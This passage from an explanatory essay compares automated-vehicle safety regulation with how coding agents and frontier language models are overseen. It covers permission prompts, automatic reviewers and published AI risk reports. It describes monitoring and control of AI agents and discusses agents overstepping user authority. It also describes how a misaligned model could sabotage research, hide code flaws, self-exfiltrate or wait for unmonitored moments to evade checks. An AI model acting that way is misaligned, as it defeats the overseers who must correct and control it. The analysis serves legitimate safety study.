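A hypothetical robotaxi has an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes snow. Its manufacturer claims that if snow starts during a trip, the car will stop in a safe place without anyone's help. The regulation calls this stopped state a "mitigated risk condition", which corresponds to the minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules on the way.

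The manufacturer divides the claim into three smaller ones: that the car recognises snow while its sensors still work well enough for it to drive, that it can nearly always reach a suitable stopping place, and that it drives there safely. It supports these with simulated snowfall on thousands of routes, a survey of stopping places, track tests with a snow machine, and winter trips with a safety driver.

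The authority's assessors read the argument and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They also choose "confirmatory tests". Under the European Commission's proposal for the guidance, they may pick scenarios from the safety case's claims, whether inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its edge or beyond it. For example, an assessor might notice that snow always begins gradually in the simulations, and ask what happens when the car leaves a long tunnel and enters a blizzard on a road with no hard shoulder.

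A few such tests can't establish that the car is safe. Even if it passes 30, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten, by the 3/*n* rule. The tests are much better at exposing a false claim. Suppose the manufacturer says the car fails to stop safely once in 1,000 snowfalls. If that were true of the scenarios tested, 30 tests would produce a failure only about 3 percent of the time, so a single failure would be strong reason to doubt the claim. The manufacturer may reply that the assessor chose unusually hard scenarios, but it then has to show how rare those scenarios are.

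After approval, the manufacturer must report cases in which the car needed to reach its mitigated risk condition and failed. However, SAE pointed out in a comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that this duty doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or that gets into conflicts with other traffic on the way. If the robotaxi stops in a live lane just beyond the tunnel, it has reached the condition, so the manufacturer doesn't have to report the stop under this duty, though a crash would be different. The manufacturer had claimed that the car stops in a *safe* place, and these reports wouldn't show whether it does. An authority that has noticed this gap could ask the manufacturer to record where every such stop happens. The Cruise crash, in which pulling over was the dangerous act, is a strong reason to do so.

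### The people who remain

The regulation covers driving features with and without a *fallback user*, a person who must take over when the system signals them to. If a feature has no fallback user, no one in the car has to approve, watch or interrupt its driving.

People elsewhere may still do some of this work. The guidance proposals require a car to have some way of responding to instructions from police and other road-safety staff, but the manufacturer may use remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. Remote assistance is less settled, and the drafting group listed it among the subjects missing from the original rules. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed common definitions and possibly new requirements for what a car does when the remote support it expects does not arrive (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). San Francisco's blackout had shown the need for such a requirement ten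 months earlier. The European Commission has also proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures of a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The manufacturer's staff take over reviewing, since they have to monitor the fleet and report to the authority. Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies build the vehicle. Britain has examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every model, but the British paper warns that the companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Aurora and PACCAR had a similar division between driving system and vehicle when they disagreed over leaving the driver's seat empty.

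Approval becomes the job of assessors, who approve each type of vehicle once instead of approving each action. Their competence matters a great deal, and mutual recognition makes it matter more. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provisions on authorities' competencies also apply to countries that only receive an approved vehicle. The British representative explained that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Suppose each authority would approve an unsound safety case 10 percent of the time, and a manufacturer with such a case applies to five of them in turn. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 percent. Authorities can reduce this risk by sharing their refusals and the reasons for them.

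The assessors will also have to work with an unfinished text. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. Japan has asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing a manoeuvre, because it is hard to find the root cause when such a system crashes. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). A forum document of 13 November 2026 gives guidance on the structure of a safety case and the evidence for it, which should at least help authorities apply the same standards.

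### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the design before sale. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), this differs from prior approval in when the regulator gets most of the evidence. With prior approval, most of it is in the approval file, while under self-certification it is in reports that the regulator collects afterwards.

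Approval before sale might not have prevented Waymo's school bus violations, because an update introduced the fault to cars already in service. The UN drafting group has listed "system updates and thresholds" among the practical matters that need more work. If small updates don't require a new assessment, the approval may soon apply only to a version of the software that cars no longer run.

The United States voted for the global regulation in June, but it has no federal standard for how an automated system must drive. In 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to adapt its equipment rules on gear controls and brakes to automated vehicles, but it had not finalised them by July. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the change to the braking standard is meant for cars without a brake pedal. At the same time, NHTSA withdrew its plan for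 AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency has issued interim guidance on exemptions for commercial deployment. The agency has also asked to renew its incident-reporting requirements for three years in a lighter form.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA also invited comments on new voluntary federal guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. It will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. For now, a company that wants to remove the driver in a state without rules like California's mainly decides for itself whether doing so is safe, as Aurora did in Texas.

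### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union accepts safety arguments for driverless cars but requires human oversight of many other AI systems. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override and stop it. Developers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

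Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026. EU legislators have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves vehicles to their own approval laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set approval rules for fully automated vehicles before the EU passed the AI Act, so legislators never had to decide whether a car with nobody at the wheel is "effectively overseen".

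An LLM agent that screens job applicants would have no such exemption, though the invented agent that deletes temporary files would probably not count as high-risk. A safety case could still help the company that makes the screening agent. Article 14 doesn't say that a person must approve each action, so the company could argue that one employee who watches 50 agents and can stop any of them provides effective oversight. It would need evidence that this employee notices serious errors in time, for instance from a trial with planted errors. Many companies today test the people who click "yes" less rigorously than this.

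The company could not use a safety case to argue that nobody needs to be able to oversee the agent. The basic duty is that people can oversee it, and proportionality governs how much oversight it needs. A lawyer might argue that proportionate oversight of a very safe agent could be none at all, but on the more natural reading, removing the overseer altogether would require a change in the law. That change might follow the vehicle rules, with an exemption for a defined use and an outside authority that examines the safety case before the agent is deployed and can later withdraw its approval.

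## Coding agents and the step from human approval to automatic approval

The companies that make coding agents, LLM agents that write and run software, decide for themselves when a person can stop approving actions, much as Aurora did with its trucks. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code, on individual and team plans. OpenAI had released a similar system for its own agent, Codex, in April. Both companies argue that human approval worked badly because people often approve commands without reading them properly.

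### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent does much of its work through operating system commands, such as those that run a test or delete a folder. The software around the language model can show a command to the user and wait for a yes or no before running it. Users can choose how often this happens.

| Setting | What the user still approves |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | Every command and file change |
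| Standing rules | Everything except the kinds of command the user has allowed in advance |
| Sandbox | Only actions that cross a fixed boundary, such as using the internet or changing files outside one folder |
| Automatic review | Almost nothing, because a second AI model approves or blocks actions |
| Full bypass | Nothing |

Claude Code used to start in the first setting, and Codex starts in the third.

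A permission prompt shows the command, which may reveal little about its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine way to rebuild a program. Depending on how a separate file defines "clean", the command can delete leftovers from the last build or the source code and its whole history, and the prompt looks the same either way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

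### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of millions of interactions to study how people supervise agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does from the user's instruction until it next stops.

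Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way, which is plausible. But new users have less need to interrupt, because someone who approves every step can reject one instead. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. About half of command-line users had written a standing rule, often one that allowed any Python command, which lets the agent do practically anything.

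The 97 percent approval rate for commands doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share. The same users reject 39 percent of the *plans* Claude presents, which is more telling. They evidently do read and object when judging whether the agent is about to do the right job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat it as consent to approve the same thing automatically in future.

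Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that developers who review code carefully also review every type of action carefully.

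### Testing people as approvers

Researchers can measure how well human approval works by planting harmful requests and counting how many people approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 volunteers on twelve requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much the prompt explained. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day.

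| What people saw | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts (Anthropic) | One per session | 14% |
| A short description of each action (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| The user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 68% |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 76% |
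| A plain description of everyday actions (Yan) | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The first row is much worse than the others, probably in part because the dangerous command was rare. The research on vigilance behind the Tempe investigation found the same effect. Anthropic's testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Real prompts are mostly harmless too, so Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the three in this respect, though not in every respect, because the testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose.

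Better prompts seem to help, although Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that the last improvement, from the log to the summary, was due to chance. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the summary, compared with 16 with the short description. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them with the summary and still let through about a quarter of the harmful requests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people working with compromised agents and concluded that a good warning should interrupt the work and be easy to check.

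Many of the seven unrequested actions in Yan's study were mild, such as buying travel insurance for $12, and some people may have been happy to approve them. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and people approved 46 percent of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. An automatic reviewer that consults a person in doubtful cases is therefore limited by that person's answers, as Waymo's software was in Austin.

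People do little better at reviewing finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79 percent of the cases where they failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between.

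### What the automatic reviewers see and decide

In Anthropic's *auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without review, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A second AI model reviews most other actions, including nearly all commands. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This keeps the agent's explanations from swaying the reviewer toward a bad decision, and keeps text planted on a web page from reaching it. A separate check scans what the agent reads for planted instructions.

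The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it considers the action again at greater length. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off logging, and it has to decide whether the user really asked for the action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

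OpenAI's Auto-review keeps the agent in a sandbox, but an automatic reviewer, instead of a person, decides whether to approve actions that go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer takes a user's override into account but may deny the action again.

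| Test | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode on 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | |
| Auto mode on 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode on the 1,053 testers' dangerous commands | 11% | |
| Auto-review on requests that OpenAI users had approved | | 0.9% |
| Auto-review on invented actions that went too far | 9.7% | |
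| Auto-review on invented attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% | |

The 17 percent comes from so few cases that the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it, for instance because a request to "clean up" some work seemed to cover overwriting its history. OpenAI calculated its 0.9 percent by treating users' approvals as correct, but some of those users were presumably clicking without reading.

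Vague instructions are much harder for an automatic reviewer to handle. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which Ji and colleagues gave an early version of auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. It let through 81 percent (115 of 142) of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 20 percent of the acceptable ones. Some of the unauthorised actions never reached the reviewer, but the reviewer missed 70 percent of those that did. A reviewer's miss rate therefore needs a description of the cases used to measure it, just as a disengagement rate needs an operational design domain (ODD).

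### The companies' arguments as safety cases

Neither company has published a safety case for automatic approval, but Anthropic's announcement contains most of the material for one. The main claim of such a case, supported by four smaller claims, would be that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

- **The approver claim:** average users catch few dangerous commands. The evidence is the 97 percent approval rate and the testers' 14 percent.
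- **The reviewer claim:** auto mode catches most of them. The evidence is that it blocked 89 percent of the testers' commands. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety company that planted attacks in coding sessions, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.
- **The field claim:** auto mode leads to less harm in real use. The evidence comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.
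- **The attack claim:** auto mode protects against planted instructions. The evidence is that none of 720 attempts succeeded in tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company.

The first two claims are well supported for people like the testers. The testers let through 86 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11 percent, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands to do more harm. Keeping human approval alongside auto mode would have added little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

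The field claim is weaker because it concerns only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flag one manual session in 100 but three auto mode sessions in 100, serious harm occurs in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and the number it flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

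The tests behind the attack claim provide little evidence about auto mode. In the same tests, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks bypassed, so the models resisted nearly all of them on their own. The 720 attempts were also ten repetitions each of 72 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario nearly always turn out alike, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 4 percent for the attack success rate on new scenarios, rather than 0.4 percent.

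Trębacz and colleagues' argument for Auto-review begins with a similar complaint, that constant prompts drive users to bypass approval entirely or set careless standing rules. They support the reviewer's reliability with the test results above, but don't report how many of the same actions a person would have caught. One advantage of their argument is that the sandbox still limits actions that never reach the reviewer, whatever the reviewer decides. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires the sandbox for its own staff and restricts which sites the agent can contact. Trębacz and colleagues also list defeaters openly. Testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and it isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

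Neither argument includes a claim about outcomes, such as a limit on how often users will lose important data per thousand sessions. Anthropic compares auto mode with an overseer who catches one dangerous command in seven, and a system can do better than that and still cause more harm than a company should accept. To make a claim about outcomes, Anthropic would need to know how often agents attempt something dangerous and how often the user can undo it. Its February study is a useful start. It estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible, although Claude classified the actions and many of them came from other companies' products.

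The scope is vague too. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it concedes elsewhere that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. A robotaxi's software enforces most of its ODD. Auto mode has a rule against unrequested production deployments, but otherwise it relies on users to recognise high-stakes tasks and switch to manual approval, which is hard when they have just stopped getting prompts. Neither company says in its argument who is responsible for an action that the reviewer wrongly allowed.

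### Interruptions as disengagements

An interruption of a coding agent looks much like a disengagement. As measures of safety, the two have the same faults, and some of them are worse for interruptions.

Users can stop a coding agent for any reason, whereas California's definition required a failure or a safety reason. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Stopping a dangerous command was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65 percent said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34 percent when it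 was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Turns are also an inconsistent unit of exposure because, unlike miles, they vary in length. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, and a very long one lasts over 45 minutes. An experienced user can therefore interrupt a larger share of turns than a new user but stop the agent less often. If a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last three, a new user who interrupts 5 percent of turns stops the agent about every 20 minutes, while an experienced user who interrupts 9 percent stops it about every 33 minutes.

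A low intervention rate also doesn't show whether the agent is good or the user is inattentive. Between August and December 2025, interventions in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop alone could mean that staff had stopped paying attention, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes real improvement more likely. California's reports did not include a second measure like this.

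### What replay adds

Engineers can often find out what a coding agent's rejected command would have done by running it on a copy of the real files, whereas they can only simulate what a car would have done if its safety driver hadn't taken over.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that tests each command before a reviewing model decides whether to approve it. Caper saves the state of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the internet switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. The reviewing model receives a short report of these effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the saved state.

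The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, and on 102 matching tasks with the same command and a harmless tool. Caper blocked the command in 84 percent of the dangerous tasks and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same model blocked the command in 62 percent of the harmless tasks, because it could not tell them apart from the dangerous ones. The researchers also ran auto mode's review procedure on these tasks, using another company's models, and 63 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced that procedure, 7 percent did. Those figures don't measure Anthropic's product, but they show how much a reviewer misses if it sees a command and not its effects. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command.

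Replay could also show how many interventions prevented harm, the figure missing from the disengagement reports. Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 permission requests, of which users denied 300. It replays the denied requests and finds that 30 would have done damage. It then replays 1,000 of the 9,700 approved requests and finds two harmful ones, which suggests about 19 in all. The users therefore caught about 30 of 49 harmful requests, or 61 percent. With only two harmful approvals in the sample, the true figure could lie anywhere between 30 and 93 percent, but the company can narrow that range by replaying the rest of the log, at little expense and no risk to anyone. It can also run next month's automatic reviewer on the same requests and compare its decisions directly with the users', whereas a carmaker cannot put two drivers in the same real emergency.

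Running a command in a copied workspace doesn't reveal all its effects. It can show that the command tries to send an email, but not what the recipient would have done with it. A program may behave differently the second time, and a malicious one may detect the sandbox and do nothing. Replaying a denied command also doesn't show what the agent would have done next. Engineers can let a copy of the agent continue from that point, but a language model may act differently each time, so they would need many runs to learn how often the agent's actions end badly.

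The company must also have kept the log and enough of the old files to run the command again. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

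## Safety arguments written for language models so far

The closest things to published safety cases for language models concern rarer and far worse events than a coding agent running a bad command, such as a model helping criminals shut down a power grid or sabotaging its developer's research. Some are meant to show that the model lacks the skill to do the harm. Others concede much of the skill and rest on the claim that the model is unlikely to try, or that somebody would stop it.

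Most of this work is recent. Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, trace it to papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety policies.

### Arguing that a model can't do it

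Buhl and colleagues sketched an *inability argument*, which claims that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer names several dangerous capabilities as red lines and gives evidence that the system does not cross them. Buhl and colleagues meant the sketch as an illustration and did not claim such a case would be sound.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute worked the idea out for one danger in Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The top claim is that a model does not have capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer has to supply four things:

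- risk models, which describe who might use the model for an attack, and how
- proxy tasks, which stand in for those attacks and are safe to run
- evaluation settings, such as the tools and the number of attempts the model gets
- the results

For example, a developer might worry that a novice could use the model to break into a water company. The proxy task is to break into a copy of a typical water company's network. The model gets common hacking tools and 50 attempts, and it fails every time. The developer argues that a model that fails against the copy would be no use against the real network, and that the same reasoning applies to every other risk model on the list.

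Even after fifty failures, the model could still succeed in up to 6 percent of attempts, by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly get in. This is the easy part to fix, because the testers can run more attempts.

The weakest step is inferring from the proxy task what the model could do in a real attack. Somebody with better prompts or tools might succeed where the testers failed, and the real network may have an easier way in that the copy lacks. Feakins and colleagues found that the template skips this step in one place, where the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The omission matters here because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of.

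Inability arguments may also stop holding as models improve. If a new model passes a test that its predecessor failed, the developer needs a different argument. This has begun to happen. In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from models that automate research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests to measure their limits, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

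The invented company whose agent deletes temporary files also relied on an inability claim, that the agent can't delete anything outside one folder. This claim depends on permission settings rather than the agent's lack of skill, so it stays true for longer as agents improve, though a sufficiently capable agent might find a way around the settings.

### Arguing that a capable model won't

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. Its longest argument concerns *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The risk considered is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. The top claim is that this risk is low. Anthropic had called the risk very low in February and raised the rating because of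 recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The argument covers Mythos 5, then Anthropic's top-of-the-line model, and Model 2, a slightly more capable one that it kept for internal use. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe. For instance, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code to help a later model, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic then separates three kinds of misalignment and asks how likely each is, how much harm it would do, and whether somebody would stop it.

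| Kind of misalignment | Is it there? | Would it lead to catastrophe? | Would somebody stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Unlikely, as the models seem only to want to do their task well | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely | Not estimated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Harder to rule out | Unlikely, as the models are not capable enough to carry it through | Likely |

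Anthropic gives four reasons for the "very unlikely" in the middle row. It saw no such misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic also thinks its training is unlikely to produce severe misalignment without some sign appearing along the way, and its tests before release found no such sign.

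All four strands assume that Anthropic would notice. It therefore makes a separate claim that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine on purpose the checks that Anthropic relies on. This is the weakest step, because several parts of the argument fail together if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is severely misaligned with a probability of 1 percent, and that Anthropic would fail to stop it 30 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.3 percent. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the model can hide from the checks. In that case a lack of bad signs means little, so misalignment might have a probability of 10 percent and go unstopped 90 percent of the time. The overall risk is then

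0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × (10% × 90%) ≈ 1.2%

That is four times the original figure, and about three-quarters of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the claim about covert capabilities is wrong.

The argument that somebody would stop a misaligned model has a similar structure. Anthropic expects such a model to attempt reversible harm many times, including in places that are monitored. If monitoring covers half of all attempts and catches half of those, it catches a quarter overall. The chance of catching a model at least once is then 94 percent if it tries ten times, but only 25 percent if it tries once. A model that can tell where the monitors are would wait for an unmonitored opportunity.

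The claim that the models can't hide things is an inability argument, so it expires too. Anthropic lists among the limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow. It also disclosed that, when it published, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK institute. Anthropic has explicitly accepted these defeaters, which BAE did not do for the Nimrod. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but can't reassure anyone who worries that Claude hides things.

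The argument has two limits that matter to anyone who wants to remove an overseer. First, it is mostly about models used inside Anthropic, where Anthropic does the monitoring. For use by customers, the conclusion is only that catastrophe is less likely than from internal use and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Second, the argument covers only catastrophe, so a model could repeatedly delete the wrong files without affecting the rating.

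### What the outside reviewers could see

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was the first of these arguments from Anthropic, which published it with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has reviewed several more since. Its access and freedom to publish have varied a lot.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on its model Opus 4.6 along with other materials. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. Reviewers working only from the developer's own document can find bad reasoning in it but not evidence that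 the developer left out.

One review shows that a poor argument can still reach the right conclusion. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

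Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes but can require narrow redactions. It says it can't make all its evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

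This is a better arrangement than the one for the Nimrod aircraft, whose independent adviser signed off on the safety case without reading it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on one assessment for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of the models. But METR's approval is not required. California's DMV can refuse a permit if it finds a safety case unpersuasive, whereas METR can only publish its disagreement, and Anthropic can redact parts of what it publishes.

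### A factor of two, more or less

That assessment tested a claim in the August report. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

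In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic added there that exceeding two "seems plausible", although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

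METR concluded in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the August report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

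The public evidence could not have settled the matter. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR relied more on other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want to reveal secrets that would help its competitors move faster. That is a respectable reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary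 to get a report at all.

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody knows whether the figure is below two. Under Buhl and colleagues' rule that the burden of proof lies with the developer, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed in August, because it could not show otherwise.

The misalignment argument relies on experience with earlier models, so the speed of progress affects it too. If models now change as much in six months as they used to in a year, a report covering February to July spans what used to be a year's worth of change, and newer models are already replacing the ones it describes.

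### Counting 300,000 tasks

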